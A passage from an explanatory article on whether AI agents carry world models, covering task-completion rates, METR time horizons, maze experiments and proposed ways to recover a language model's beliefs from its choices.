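Competence was uneven across environments too. GPT-4o-mini completed 97% of tasks in TextWorld, 13% in SciWorld, 8% in ALFWorld and 6% in WebShop. Stronger models were more even, but GPT-5 still failed about half of the WebShop tasks. Some of those tasks may have been impossible to complete perfectly, in which case the true δ is lower than the failure rate.

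### Longer tasks and deeper goals

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. METR (May 2026) estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half of all tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) gives a length of about 3 hours for an 80% success rate. These results are for a post-trained model that uses tools.

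If a perfect agent would complete every task, success rates of 80% on three-hour tasks and 50% on 16-hour tasks mean average failure rates of 0.2 and 0.5. The first is well below Cifuentes's limit of one half and the second is equal to it, but the limit applies to every goal, not to the average. An 80% success rate could mean that the model always completes four-fifths of the tasks and never completes the rest, each of which would then have a δ of 1.

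The two figures suggest that tasks differ in this way. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, a model with an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task would have a 50% chance at about nine hours, not 16. The risk per hour may be lower in long tasks that suit the model than in others. The evidence is thin, because the two numbers come from different organisations and the gap could also arise if models have more chances to correct their mistakes in long tasks.

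Task length is only a rough proxy for goal depth. Sixteen hours of human work might be hundreds of routine changes to a program, or a long search for one idea. A human or AI programmer can usually retry after a failed test, whereas an agent in the theorem fails the whole sequence if it misses one required step. METR's tasks also don't share a single environment, so a longer time horizon doesn't show that a model can handle deeper goals in any particular environment.

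The mazes show that a task with more sub-goals is not necessarily harder. In one maze, GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, open a door with it and then reach the goal. It succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were among the best available. In the densest mazes, where it had only one goal, it chose a best move just two-thirds of the time.

An experiment on depth would have to add steps without changing the difficulty of each one. For the maintenance robot, the goal could simply require more than three successes in ten attempts, then more than six in twenty, then more than fifteen in fifty, always with the same belt and button.

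### Recovering a world model from a language model

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to run the recovery procedures of Richens and colleagues or Cifuentes on a language model. The experiments described earlier used small simulated agents.

Asking the questions would take little effort, because an outsider needs only the model's first action. With an open base model, the outsider can read the probabilities of "red" and "green" directly. These probabilities are less useful with a model that reasons first. Arghal and colleagues found that such a model gives its chosen action a probability close to 1 by the time it has finished reasoning, so they estimated its preferences from how often it chose each action over repeated runs.

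If a model presses red 60% of the time at some threshold, red will be the majority choice in only 63% of sets of ten runs, but in about 97% of sets of a hundred. Six questions can locate a probability from fifty attempts, so at a hundred runs per question this would take 600 short answers.

The difficult part is still checking that the model would carry out its plans nearly as well as possible. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this check by assuming that the agent has a world model and makes nearly the best choices according to it. The same procedure then recovers what the agent believes about the environment, right or wrong, and the outsider can compare those beliefs with the facts.

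This variant is attractive for language models because a model that carries out plans badly may still choose sensibly between them. But it assumes that the model has a world model, which the original theorem was meant to prove. It also requires the model's choices to reflect the same beliefs consistently. Models whose answers change with the wording of the prompt may not meet that condition, and a tester would have to ask each question in several wordings to find out.

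Lu and colleagues plan two extensions of their method that would help here. One would cover agents that choose at random, and the other would identify well-understood transitions without first knowing their true probabilities. Richens and colleagues suggest trying their procedure on agents trained to follow goals written in formal logic. Unlike a model trained on web pages, those agents were at least trained on goals of the right form.
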